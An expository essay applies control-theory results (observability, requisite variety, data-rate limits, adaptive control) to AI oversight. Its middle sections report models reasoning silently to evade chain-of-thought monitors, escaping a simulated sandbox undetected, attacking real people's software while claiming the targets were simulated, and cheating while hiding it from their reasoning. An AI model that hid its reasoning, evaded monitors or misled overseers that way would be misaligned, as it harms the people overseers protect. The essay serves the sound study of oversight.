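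The rank test is pass/fail, so a system can pass even when small measurement errors would make the estimated state useless. If x1 grew at 0.09 instead of decaying, the formula for x2 would divide by 0.01, the difference between the two growth rates. An error of 0.01 in the measured slope would then put the estimate of x2 off by 1.

### Detectability

Suppose instead that x2 decays at a rate of 0.1 and the sensor reads only x1. The system still fails the rank test, but x2 fades whether or not anyone sees it. Engineers call a system *detectable* if every part of the state hidden from the outputs dies away by itself. To stabilize a linear system through its sensors, a controller needs detectability rather than full observability. (It also needs the counterpart for corrections, that any part of the state they cannot reach dies away too.)

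The test for detectability applies only to the kinds of deviation that do not fade. For each eigenvalue λ of A whose real part is zero or positive, stacking A − λI on C must give a matrix of rank n, where I is the identity matrix. In the original example, the only such eigenvalue is 0.1. The second column of the stacked matrix is then all zeros, so its rank is below n and the system fails the test.

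An overseer can apply the same distinction to an AI agent, at least loosely. An agent clearing disk space might wrongly believe that a folder of backups is temporary. This hidden error dies away if the belief disappears when the task ends, but it can grow if the agent writes the belief into notes that later agents copy and build on. Even an error that dies away can do harm, because detectability only guarantees what happens in the long run, and the agent may delete the backups before the task ends.

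### Controllable and unobservable at once

A linear system is *controllable* if some sequence of corrections can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The test resembles the one for observability, except that it requires n linearly independent columns among those of B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B.

If the correction in the two-variable example pushes x1 and x2 equally, then B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (−1, 0.1). These columns are independent, so the system is controllable. But it is unobservable if the sensor reads only x1. Anyone who knew x2 could steer it to zero, but x2 can't be determined from the sensor's readings.

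This is easy to miss because of a theorem called *duality*. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns and leaves its rank unchanged, so if B, AB and the rest pass the test for controllability, their transposes Bᵀ, BᵀAᵀ and the rest pass the test for observability. The system with dynamics A and corrections B is therefore controllable exactly when a different system, with dynamics Aᵀ and sensor Bᵀ, is observable. In the example, Aᵀ is the same as A, and Bᵀ is a sensor that reads x1 + x2. Duality therefore links pushing both variables to reading their sum, but implies nothing about a sensor that reads x1 alone.

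A system's state can be controllable without being observable, as the example shows. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems that limit what AI or its overseers can do, correctly calls state uncontrollability the dual of unobservability, but wrongly infers that "state controllability is impossible without observability". A controller that has to rely on its sensors cannot stabilize an undetectable system, so a weaker form of the claim does hold. The weaker form is usually the relevant one for AI oversight, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy. If a system is controllable but unobservable, it needs better sensors, and more power to intervene will not help.

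Brcic and Yampolskiy's claim about the cause of unobservability is better supported. If two different states lead to the same outputs, the information that separates them is lost, and collecting more of the same data cannot recover it.

### Every number, but no key

By contrast, a language model's developer can record its entire numerical state. This state consists of *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes with its weights as it processes text. In Kalman's terms, C is the identity matrix, so the model passes the rank test immediately. The developer may not even need to record the activations, because in a standard language model anyone with the weights and the text so far can recompute them, apart from rounding. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued on similar grounds that observability is nearly total.

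Users are in a worse position because companies often start a conversation with instructions that users cannot see, so part of the model's input is unknown to them. Two different sets of instructions can produce the same first reply but leave the model in different states, which lead to different replies later.

An overseer wants to know whether the agent has mistaken the backups for temporary files, or whether it is about to break a rule. Such properties depend on the agent's activations. The developer can read every activation, but nobody has a general formula for working out these properties from them. By contrast, the engineer in the two-variable example knew from the start what x2 was.

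Reading a large language model's program does not tell an overseer how to interpret it either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, points out that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code. A programmer wrote that code, for a game with a few thousand positions. Training set the language model's billions of weights, and no comments explain what they do.

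Some theorems in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey suggest that researchers cannot work out what activations mean from their structure alone. The theorems apply to data in which an unknown nonlinear rule has mixed hidden, independent causes. Without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of causes fit such data equally well. A researcher who tries to split activations into meaningful components without labels faces a similar ambiguity, and more recordings would not remove it. Labels and well-chosen assumptions can rule out most of the alternatives.

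*Interpretability* research studies how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. A common tool is the *probe*, a small program trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, to score new activations for the same property. A probe can learn only the distinctions its examples contain, so it may miss a kind of dishonesty that nobody thought to include.

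Companies already use these tools. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which probes form the lowest layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. This order suggests that OpenAI treats a probe's score as a reason to look further, not as proof of misalignment. Parts of the key are also available for particular faults. OpenAI's researchers had earlier traced much of the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code to one internal pattern, the "toxic persona".

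Anthropic has tried the harder task of judging whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure from the company's system card, the safety report published with a model. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the awareness to something the model did. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models.

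Nobody could have produced such a figure a few years ago, and it concerns the sort of property that overseers care about, but it still depends on a judge's interpretation of incomplete evidence. cheema also complains that the system card does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, and an engineer would not accept a measurement that showed only that there was some effect.

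### Written reasoning as a sensor

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This text, the *chain of thought*, is in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it without having to translate numbers into meanings. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it as an imperfect but promising way to catch an intention to misbehave, and warns that developers' decisions could make this monitoring less effective. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

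The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studies how well such monitoring works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is a looser requirement than observability, because a monitor has to detect only the part of the state that matters rather than reconstruct all of it.

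Written reasoning is a good sensor only if the model needs to write to think. A person who can multiply two numbers mentally leaves no working to check. AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve. These times measure difficulty for a person, not how long the model took, and skill at silent mathematics may not carry over to silently planning a harmful act.

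The trend seems to come from the same improvements that make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links silent reasoning to lower *perplexity*, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten possibilities. Developers try to reduce perplexity because doing so generally makes a model better at everything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and adds that some design changes strengthen it. GPT-6 Astra reportedly passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before writing each word.

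The sensor also becomes less trustworthy if a model can choose what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls this ability "controllability", which is unrelated to Kalman's term. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results. It tested 13 models on instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lower-case letters. No model complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and the models complied less often when they reasoned for longer.

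OpenAI's November study undercut that reassurance by finding that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. The March study had found the opposite effect for reinforcement learning in one small model trained on mathematics, whose score fell more than tenfold, so the effect probably depends on what the training rewards. The March study also missed how much control Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had over its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that it had more than any later model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist.

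AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网. The models still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models.

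Even complete and unguarded reasoning can mislead. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the written reasoning would have classed the attack as a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

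*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 AISI report, based on 25 expert interviews, which forecast that oversight would become harder. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. In AISI's view, monitoring remains useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. That currently covers a good deal, since an agent's tasks can run for many hours. But the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down can change, and AISI sees no sign that the trend towards weaker monitorability will reverse by itself.

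### When measurement changes the system

Kalman's observability test assumes that measuring a system does not change it, so the system's dynamics (A) and the mapping from its state to the sensor readings (C) are the same whether or not anyone is measuring. A thermometer meets this assumption well enough, but an AI model may behave differently in response to signs that it is being evaluated.

Suppose that in the earlier two-variable system, with a sensor that reads x1 + x2, x2 shrinks at a rate of 0.1 while the sensor is on and grows at 0.1 while it is off. During a test, the system passes the rank test, and the overseer works out x2 correctly and sees it fall by almost two-thirds in ten units of time. Ten units after the sensor goes off, x2 is back where it started and still growing. The overseer's measurements were all accurate, but the overseer wrongly concluded from them that x2 would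 also shrink with the sensor off.

Adding a state variable for how strongly the model suspects a test would give the system fixed rules again, though probably not linear ones. The overseer would then have to learn how the model behaves at low suspicion as well as high, and tests may rarely produce low suspicion. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 per cent of the runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is a much looser criterion than the one behind Anthropic's 43 per cent, because a model can consider the possibility, dismiss it and carry on as before. But at that rate, only about four runs in a hundred would show how the model behaves when the idea does not occur to it, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways.

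Leaving the sensor on permanently would solve the problem in the two-variable example, because the system would then run only in the condition the overseer measures. This is a reason to monitor AI agents during real work as well as tests. However, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, so the monitor had less to read.

Training on the measurements can do more lasting damage because it changes the sensor. Cheng cites an experiment from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, separate from any released model, the system that gave out rewards had access to the model's reasoning. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of cheats that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable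 run with the reasoning hidden from the reward system, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Baker and colleagues' penalty on incriminating reasoning had an effect similar to that of the first run.

This is why OpenAI says it avoids directly rewarding or penalizing the reasoning of its most advanced models. Some training may strengthen the sensor instead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to satisfy. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. But the reward measures only how well the reasoning predicts the output, and reasoning can predict an attack perfectly while giving a false excuse for it, as Mythos 5's did.

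## How much information and complexity an overseer needs

A sensor can supply too little information even when all its readings are true. Four theorems cover what a controller must be able to do, contain or learn. They are sound, but none of them compares the controller's complexity with the plant's. People can still point to them in support of a common argument about AI, which stems from the concern about too little information. The argument is that a controller cannot control a plant more complex than itself, so overseers cannot control an advanced AI system, which is more complex than they are.

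### The law of requisite variety

The oldest of the four comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) presents it as a game on a table of outcomes. A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row. A player called R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby calls the number of different possibilities *variety*, and R tries to keep the variety of outcomes low.

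Suppose a disturbance heats a tank by a whole number of degrees from 1 to 8, and the regulator can either do nothing or cool the tank by 4 degrees. Doing nothing leaves the tank 1 to 8 degrees too warm, while cooling leaves it somewhere between 3 degrees too cold and 4 degrees too warm. The regulator's best plan is to ignore disturbances of 1 to 4 degrees and cool the tank after larger ones. The tank then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm, so having two responses reduces eight possible disturbances to four possible outcomes.

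No plan can do better, because no outcome appears twice in the same column. R's plan selects one cell in each of the eight rows, and each outcome can fill at most two of those cells, one from each column. The eight cells therefore contain at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses produce at least r/c different outcomes. Measured in bits, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses, which here is 3 − 1 = 2.

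Ashby stresses that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, since it is a statement about tables. No invention can overturn it, but it applies to a real controller only if the controller's table has no repeats within a column. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers miss good options.

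One such option is a stop action, a third response that drains the tank and refills it at the right temperature. Its column contains the same outcome eight times, so R can reduce eight outcomes to one without looking at D's move. Ashby at first left out tables with repeats because they make R's game "too easy to be of interest". He later extended the law to tables where an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, for which the minimum falls to r/(kc). With k = 8 and three responses, the minimum is 8/24, which is less than one outcome and so imposes no restriction.

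Passive protection works in a similar way. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who must see and parry each thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell blunts many kinds of bites and blows. A sandbox that gives an AI agent no connection to the outside world is closer to the shell.

The law also counts outcomes regardless of whether any of them are bad. If the tank can safely be up to 4 degrees too warm, the regulator with two responses succeeds completely, although four outcomes remain. Ashby himself defined regulation as successful when the outcome always falls within an acceptable set.

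Both points matter for AI oversight. Suppose an agent might propose any of eight actions, five useful and three harmful, and a reviewer can only approve or block. If the reviewer approves the useful actions and blocks the rest, six outcomes are possible: five kinds of useful work, and one in which nothing happens. That is more than the four outcomes in the tank example, but there is no reason to reduce the variety of useful work. Even if the agent had a billion possible actions, the reviewer would still need only two responses, as long as they could tell which actions were harmful.

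Blocking is an exception to the law only if it leads to the same acceptable outcome every time. If an agent has already deleted some files, the loss that remains after halting it depends on which files it deleted. And if the AI system is running a ventilator, an outcome in which nothing happens is not acceptable.

Ashby also restates the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can remove no more variety than it can transmit. An exercise in the book describes a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him reports at 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they transmit 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million needed for complete regulation. But a general can win without answering every enemy movement, as long as the reports cover the movements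 that matter.

### Whether a good regulator must contain a model

Even if an overseer needs few responses, it might still have to contain a model of the plant to choose among them. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) proves a much weaker result than its title suggests.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state s of the system and the regulator's response r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. They call it optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, meaning z is as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so r is a function of s.

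Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response leading to outcome z1 and sometimes one leading to a different outcome, z2. Shifting a little probability between the two responses, in the right direction, would make the probabilities of z1 and z2 more unequal and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, and discarding all but one of them doesn't change that outcome.

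Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. By that definition, a regulator that presses an off switch in every state is a model of any system. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects to its definition of a model and to its hidden assumption that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. Low entropy is also an odd goal because, as a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, it requires a narrow spread of outcomes but does not specify where the centre should be. For example, a room that is always at 45°C meets this goal because its temperature has zero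 entropy.

Wentworth's repaired theorem gives conditions under which a regulator really must store a model:

- It makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected benefit.
- It receives some information early and has to remember what it needs until later information arrives.
- It stores as little as it can.
- The later information can pose many different decisions, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would sometimes call for different choices.

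The regulator's memory must then be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's possible states, given its early information. If it stored two different distributions as the same memory, it would make some later decision worse.

For example, suppose a monitor learns which of four equally likely folders holds a customer's backups, and an agent later asks to delete a folder. If the agent can only ask about the first folder, the monitor need only remember whether the backups are there, which takes 0.81 bits on average, but if the agent may ask about any of the four, the monitor must remember which folder holds them, which takes 2 bits. The monitor needs more memory in the second case because it may face a wider range of decisions, although the agent is equally complex in both.

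Control engineers have a separate result called the *internal model principle*. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. The linear time-invariant case follows from the sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L). Feedback removes a steady cycle completely only if S is zero at the cycle's frequency, so L must be infinite there. Some part of the loop, usually the controller, must therefore be able to produce the same cycle by itself.

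To cancel a constant disturbance, the controller needs only an *integrator*, which adds up past errors. Without one, the cruise control left a small part of a slope's effect uncorrected. With one, the throttle keeps opening until the error is gone, and the controller has to store just one number. To cancel a daily cycle, it has to store two, the cycle's size and timing. So the controller needs a model of the disturbance, but that model can be far simpler than the plant. An overseer of an AI system may not know what kind of disturbance to expect, which is a different problem from being too simple.

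Virgo and colleagues say that general versions of the internal model principle often need strong assumptions. They prove a result that needs hardly any, for systems that change in steps and without randomness. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within acceptable limits indefinitely, from at least one starting point, an observer can always describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. But the beliefs may be trivial, and this is how they account for simple devices that regulate well with no apparent model. Because the theorem allows trivial models, it cannot show that an overseer has to be complex.

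### What each bit of observation can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measure the benefit of observation directly. Let X be the plant's state before the controller acts and C the action it chooses. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the choice of action reflects about the state. They prove that

entropy removed with observation ≤ entropy removed without observation + I(X;C).

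Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could have removed without observation. In this inequality, the "without observation" term is the largest reduction that any one available action could achieve, whatever the initial uncertainty.

This is because observing the plant lowers the controller's uncertainty about X by I(X;C) on average. The action it then chooses affects the remaining possibilities just as it would if the controller had picked it blindly, so the action can reduce the remaining uncertainty by no more than the first term.

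Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a plant with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping the state without measuring it first leaves the uncertainty unchanged. A controller that measures the state can flip every 1 to 0 and leave every 0 alone, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty.

The first term can be large enough to make observation unnecessary. For a plant with eight equally likely states, or 3 bits of uncertainty, the bound gives these minimums:

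| Actions available | Bits removed without observation | Further bits needed to reach one known state |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the eight states | 0 | 3 |
| Merging the states in pairs | 1 | 2 |
| Resetting to a fixed state | 3 | 0 |

In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd call this kind of reset a *many-to-one* action. They compare control without observation to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. Restoring a server from a clean copy is many-to-one because it returns the server to the same state after different kinds of tampering.

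Some actions are *one-to-many* and make the first term negative. If an overseer sends an agent a new instruction that the agent may interpret in several ways, the overseer can end up less certain about the agent's behaviour. The overseer then needs to observe more just to make up for the side effects of the correction.

The bound covers a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the bound. Other strategies may break it, since a controller can reuse information from earlier steps. Overseers of long tasks therefore cannot treat the limit of one bit per bit as a running budget.

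As Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge, reducing entropy is also only a prerequisite for control, because a plant can be perfectly predictable but in the wrong state.

### One bit per doubling time

In an unstable plant uncertainty grows by itself, so the controller needs a continuing supply of information. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum. Consider a deviation x that grows by a factor λ at each step:

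x_{k+1} = λx_k + u_k + w_k,

where u is the correction and w is a disturbance between −½ and ½. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width W. A message of b bits can tell it which of 2ᵇ equal parts of the interval contains x. By the next step, that part has stretched by a factor of λ and the disturbance has added 1 to its width. The correction can move the interval but cannot shrink it. The width stays at W if

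λW/2ᵇ + 1 = W, which gives W = 1/(1 − λ/2ᵇ).

This has a positive solution only if 2ᵇ is greater than λ, so b must exceed log₂ λ.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, work through a case with λ = 1.5, where the minimum is 0.58 bits per step. One bit per step is enough to keep a deviation x that starts at zero always between −2 and 2. The bit indicates whether x is positive, and the controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 if it is not.

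For a linear plant with several variables, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues. Yüksel credits versions of this result to Wong and Brockett, Baillieul, Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans. The same sum appears in the waterbed bound for learning controllers. Stable parts add nothing to the sum, so a plant with a million stable variables and one unstable variable needs the same rate as the unstable variable alone.

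In continuous time, a controller needs at least one bit per doubling time for each deviation that grows independently. That is about 4.5 bits a second for balancing a one-metre stick and 8.7 for the X-29 aircraft at its most unstable. If a fault in an AI system doubled every day, the overseer would need slightly more than one bit a day.

These rates keep the deviation bounded but not necessarily small. With one bit per step and λ = 1.9, the formula gives W = 20, or 20 times the range of the disturbance. With eight bits, W is barely above 1. The calculation also assumes that the controller knows λ and can apply any correction at once, so the limits set by delay and authority still apply.

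Knowing the form of the disturbance can reduce the number of bits needed. Sahai and Mitter mention a disturbance that is always exactly +1 or −1 acting on a plant with λ = 4. The general formula gives 2 bits per step, but one is enough to identify which of the two values occurred.

### Why noisy channels demand more

So far we have assumed that every message arrives intact. A noisy channel is usually measured by its *Shannon capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry messages with the chance of error kept as low as we like. Reaching that rate can require waiting for a long block of data before decoding any of it, and an unstable plant keeps moving during the wait. Sahai and Mitter show that Shannon capacity can therefore overstate how useful a channel is for control.

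Suppose a deviation doubles every step and each message carries ten bits, but half of the messages are lost at random. The channel's capacity is five bits per step, five times the one-bit minimum. The chance of losing k messages in a row is (1/2)ᵏ, and a disturbance grows by a factor of 2ᵏ over those k steps, so its square grows by 4ᵏ. Runs of k losses contribute about (1/2)ᵏ × 4ᵏ = 2ᵏ to the mean-square deviation, so the total grows without limit. The mean-square deviation stays finite only if fewer than a quarter of the messages are lost, however many bits each one carries.

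Sahai and Mitter's measure, *anytime capacity*, requires the probability that the controller is still wrong about an old message to fall exponentially with the message's age, and fast enough to outpace the growth of the deviation. The required speed depends on how heavily one counts rare, very large deviations. Yüksel cites a theorem that requires only that a memoryless channel's Shannon capacity exceed the sum of log₂|λ|, but it guarantees only that the plant's long-run averages converge. Rare, very large deviations are often the main concern in AI safety, so the stricter anytime requirement is usually appropriate.

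If a monitor has an independent chance of catching a fault at each check, it satisfies the anytime condition as long as misses are rare enough. But if one fault in a hundred is of a kind the monitor can never recognize, the chance of still missing a fault never falls below 1 per cent, however many checks it makes. More logging of the same kind would not help with a fault that doubles between checks.

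The theorems also restrict the kind of noise a channel can have. Yüksel's conditions require a channel's errors to depend only on what passes through it, and not in any other way on the plant's starting state or disturbances. An AI agent that writes misleading explanations when it is doing something wrong breaks this condition, because the errors then occur exactly when accuracy matters most.

### Raw, relevant and trustworthy bits

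An overseer can usually take in enough bits. At Ashby's figure of two bits per letter, a person who reads 250 five-letter words a minute takes in about 2,500 bits a minute, while controlling a fault that doubles daily requires about one bit a day. One person could fall short when watching 10,000 agents, each with its own error doubling every minute, because that would require at least 10,000 bits a minute. A monitoring program can read much faster than that.

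Relevant bits are scarcer, though an overseer needs few of them. If one action in a hundred is harmful, identifying the harmful ones takes only 0.08 bits per action on average. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 5 per cent of harmless ones supplies about 0.033 bits per action, two-fifths of the requirement. Longer logs help only if they contain the missing evidence and the monitor can interpret it. For example, whether a deletion is harmful may depend on whether the customer has another copy, which an agent's log may not record.

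The most serious shortage is of trustworthy information. If the agent disguises its harmful actions so well that the monitor flags only 5 per cent of them, the same rate as for harmless ones, the flags carry no information about harm, even though the logs are as long as before. Testing the monitor on agents that hide nothing would still give a figure of 0.033 bits per action. The loss was only partial in the Gemini 4 training experiment, where the model's reasoning left out a growing share of its cheats.

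An overseer who cannot trust any of the evidence can still use many-to-one actions, such as blocking everything, because they require no evidence. But if one in a hundred of the AI's actions is harmful, blocking everything also stops 99 harmless actions for each harmful one.

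## Limits on controlling a system whose behaviour is unknown

The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller knows how fast a deviation grows, and most of the other limits also assume that the plant's dynamics are known. An overseer of a new AI model lacks this knowledge and must learn how the model behaves while correcting it. For a few simple kinds of plant, control theorists have worked out exactly how much uncertainty feedback can overcome.

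### The steepest unknown plant

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, study a plant with one state variable:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

Here f is the plant's own response, u is the correction, and w is a disturbance of limited but unknown size. The controller measures x exactly, keeps a full record of the past and can apply a correction of any size. If f were known, the controller could set u = −f(x) and leave only the disturbance, however steep f was. But all that is known about f is that its steepness does not exceed some number L. Xie and Guo asked how large L can be before every causal controller fails for some f.

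They measure steepness by a *generalised Lipschitz constant*. This is, in effect, the smallest L for which some fixed number A satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + A for all x and y.

Because A allows for jumps of limited size, L measures how much one step can stretch the distance between two states that were already far apart. L is 3 for f(x) = 3x, and it is 0 for any f whose values stay within fixed limits, however erratic f is.

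The critical value of L is 3/2 + √2, about 2.91, which *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) calls the Xie-Guo constant. A single controller can keep the state bounded for every such f if L is below this value. When L is at or above it, every causal controller, including any that learns, has some f for which the state grows without limit.

### Learning from the nearest past case

A simple controller works below the threshold. It finds the state closest to the current one among those the plant has already been in, and predicts that the plant will respond as it did then. If the two states are very close, the controller uses the prediction to steer the plant towards its target. Otherwise it steers the plant towards the middle of the range visited so far, where its next prediction is likely to be better.

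A short calculation shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the state is escaping, so that each new state lies outside the range visited so far, and ignore A and the disturbance, which hardly matter at large distances. Let dₙ be the distance from the newest state to its nearest predecessor, and Bₙ the length of the range including the newest state. The guess is wrong by at most L × dₙ. The controller aims at the middle, so in the worst case the next state overshoots the edge of the range by

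dₙ₊₁ = L × dₙ − Bₙ/2.

The range then grows by dₙ₊₁. Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives

dₙ₊₁ = (L + ½)dₙ − L × dₙ₋₁.

Steady growth by a factor z per step requires z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. For L above 1, this has real solutions only if (L + ½)² is at least 4L, which means L is at least 3/2 + √2. Below that value, dₙ oscillates, so it eventually turns negative and the state lands back inside the range.

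For example, suppose the range has length 2 and the newest state is 1 from its nearest neighbour. If L is 3, the guess can be wrong by 3, which puts the next state 2 beyond the edge. The range is then 4 long and the guess can be wrong by 6, which puts the next state 4 beyond the edge, and the overshoot keeps doubling for ever. If L is 2, the overshoots are 1 and then 0.5, and the third attempt lands inside the range. Once the state stays bounded, it must keep coming close to earlier values, so the guesses improve until the controller can hold its target.

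Aiming elsewhere does not help, because f could take any value within L × dₙ of the guess and still fit the past observations. For any correction, one end of that interval sends the state at least L × dₙ from the middle. Xie and Guo build the bad f by choosing the worse end at each step and connecting the values.

The bad f therefore depends on the controller, and a different controller designed with knowledge of that f could cancel it. The theorem shows that no single controller can handle all plants of that steepness.

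Even a little prior knowledge raises the threshold. If f is known to be symmetric, each observation reveals the response at both x and −x. The same kind of calculation then gives z² − Lz + L = 0 and a threshold of 4.

The limit on L is lower when the plant's next state depends on several previous states. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys results for such plants. When the next state depends on the last two, every controller fails for some f once L reaches about 1.8. When Guo wrote, it was not known whether a controller could succeed for every f with L just below that figure.

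### One unknown number

A controller usually knows something about the form of f. Guo also considers plants in which it knows everything except one number, θ:

x(t+1) = θf(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where f is known and grows like xᵇ for large x, and θ and the noise w are Gaussian. Without noise, a single observation would reveal θ, and control would be trivial for any b. With noise, the critical exponent is 4. Below 4, the controller can estimate θ by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, and cancel the estimated response. At 4 or above, whatever the controller does, there is a positive probability that the state runs away faster than exponentially.

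The runaway happens even though the estimate of θ keeps improving. If the noise has a typical size of 1, the controller can estimate θ from an observation at state x with an error of about 1/xᵇ. At the next state, x′, the controller cancels its estimate of θx′ᵇ and leaves an error of about (x′/x)ᵇ, which becomes the state after that.

Suppose two successive states are 10 and 100. With b = 3, the next three states are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the disturbance dies out. With b = 4, they are about 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶. The error in θ falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ over these three steps, but the plant multiplies it by the fourth power of the state, which grows faster than the error shrinks.

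More unknown numbers make the problem harder. For a plant that is a sum of powers of x with unknown coefficients, Guo gives a polynomial test for failure. With enough coefficients, feedback can fail in general whenever the largest exponent exceeds 1. *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?* (2018) shows that a plant with many unknowns can grow much faster than linearly at times and still be controllable.

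### An unknown exponent

The result above assumes that b is known. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, September 2026) shows what happens when both a and b are unknown. The plant's response is axᵇ (with the sign of x), and the disturbance never exceeds a known limit.

One observation cannot determine both a and b. A response of 1,000 at x = 10 fits a = 1 and b = 3, but it also fits a = 10 and b = 2. At x = 100, the first pair gives a response of 1,000,000 and the second gives 100,000. The controller therefore has to compare observations at different sizes of x while keeping the state bounded.

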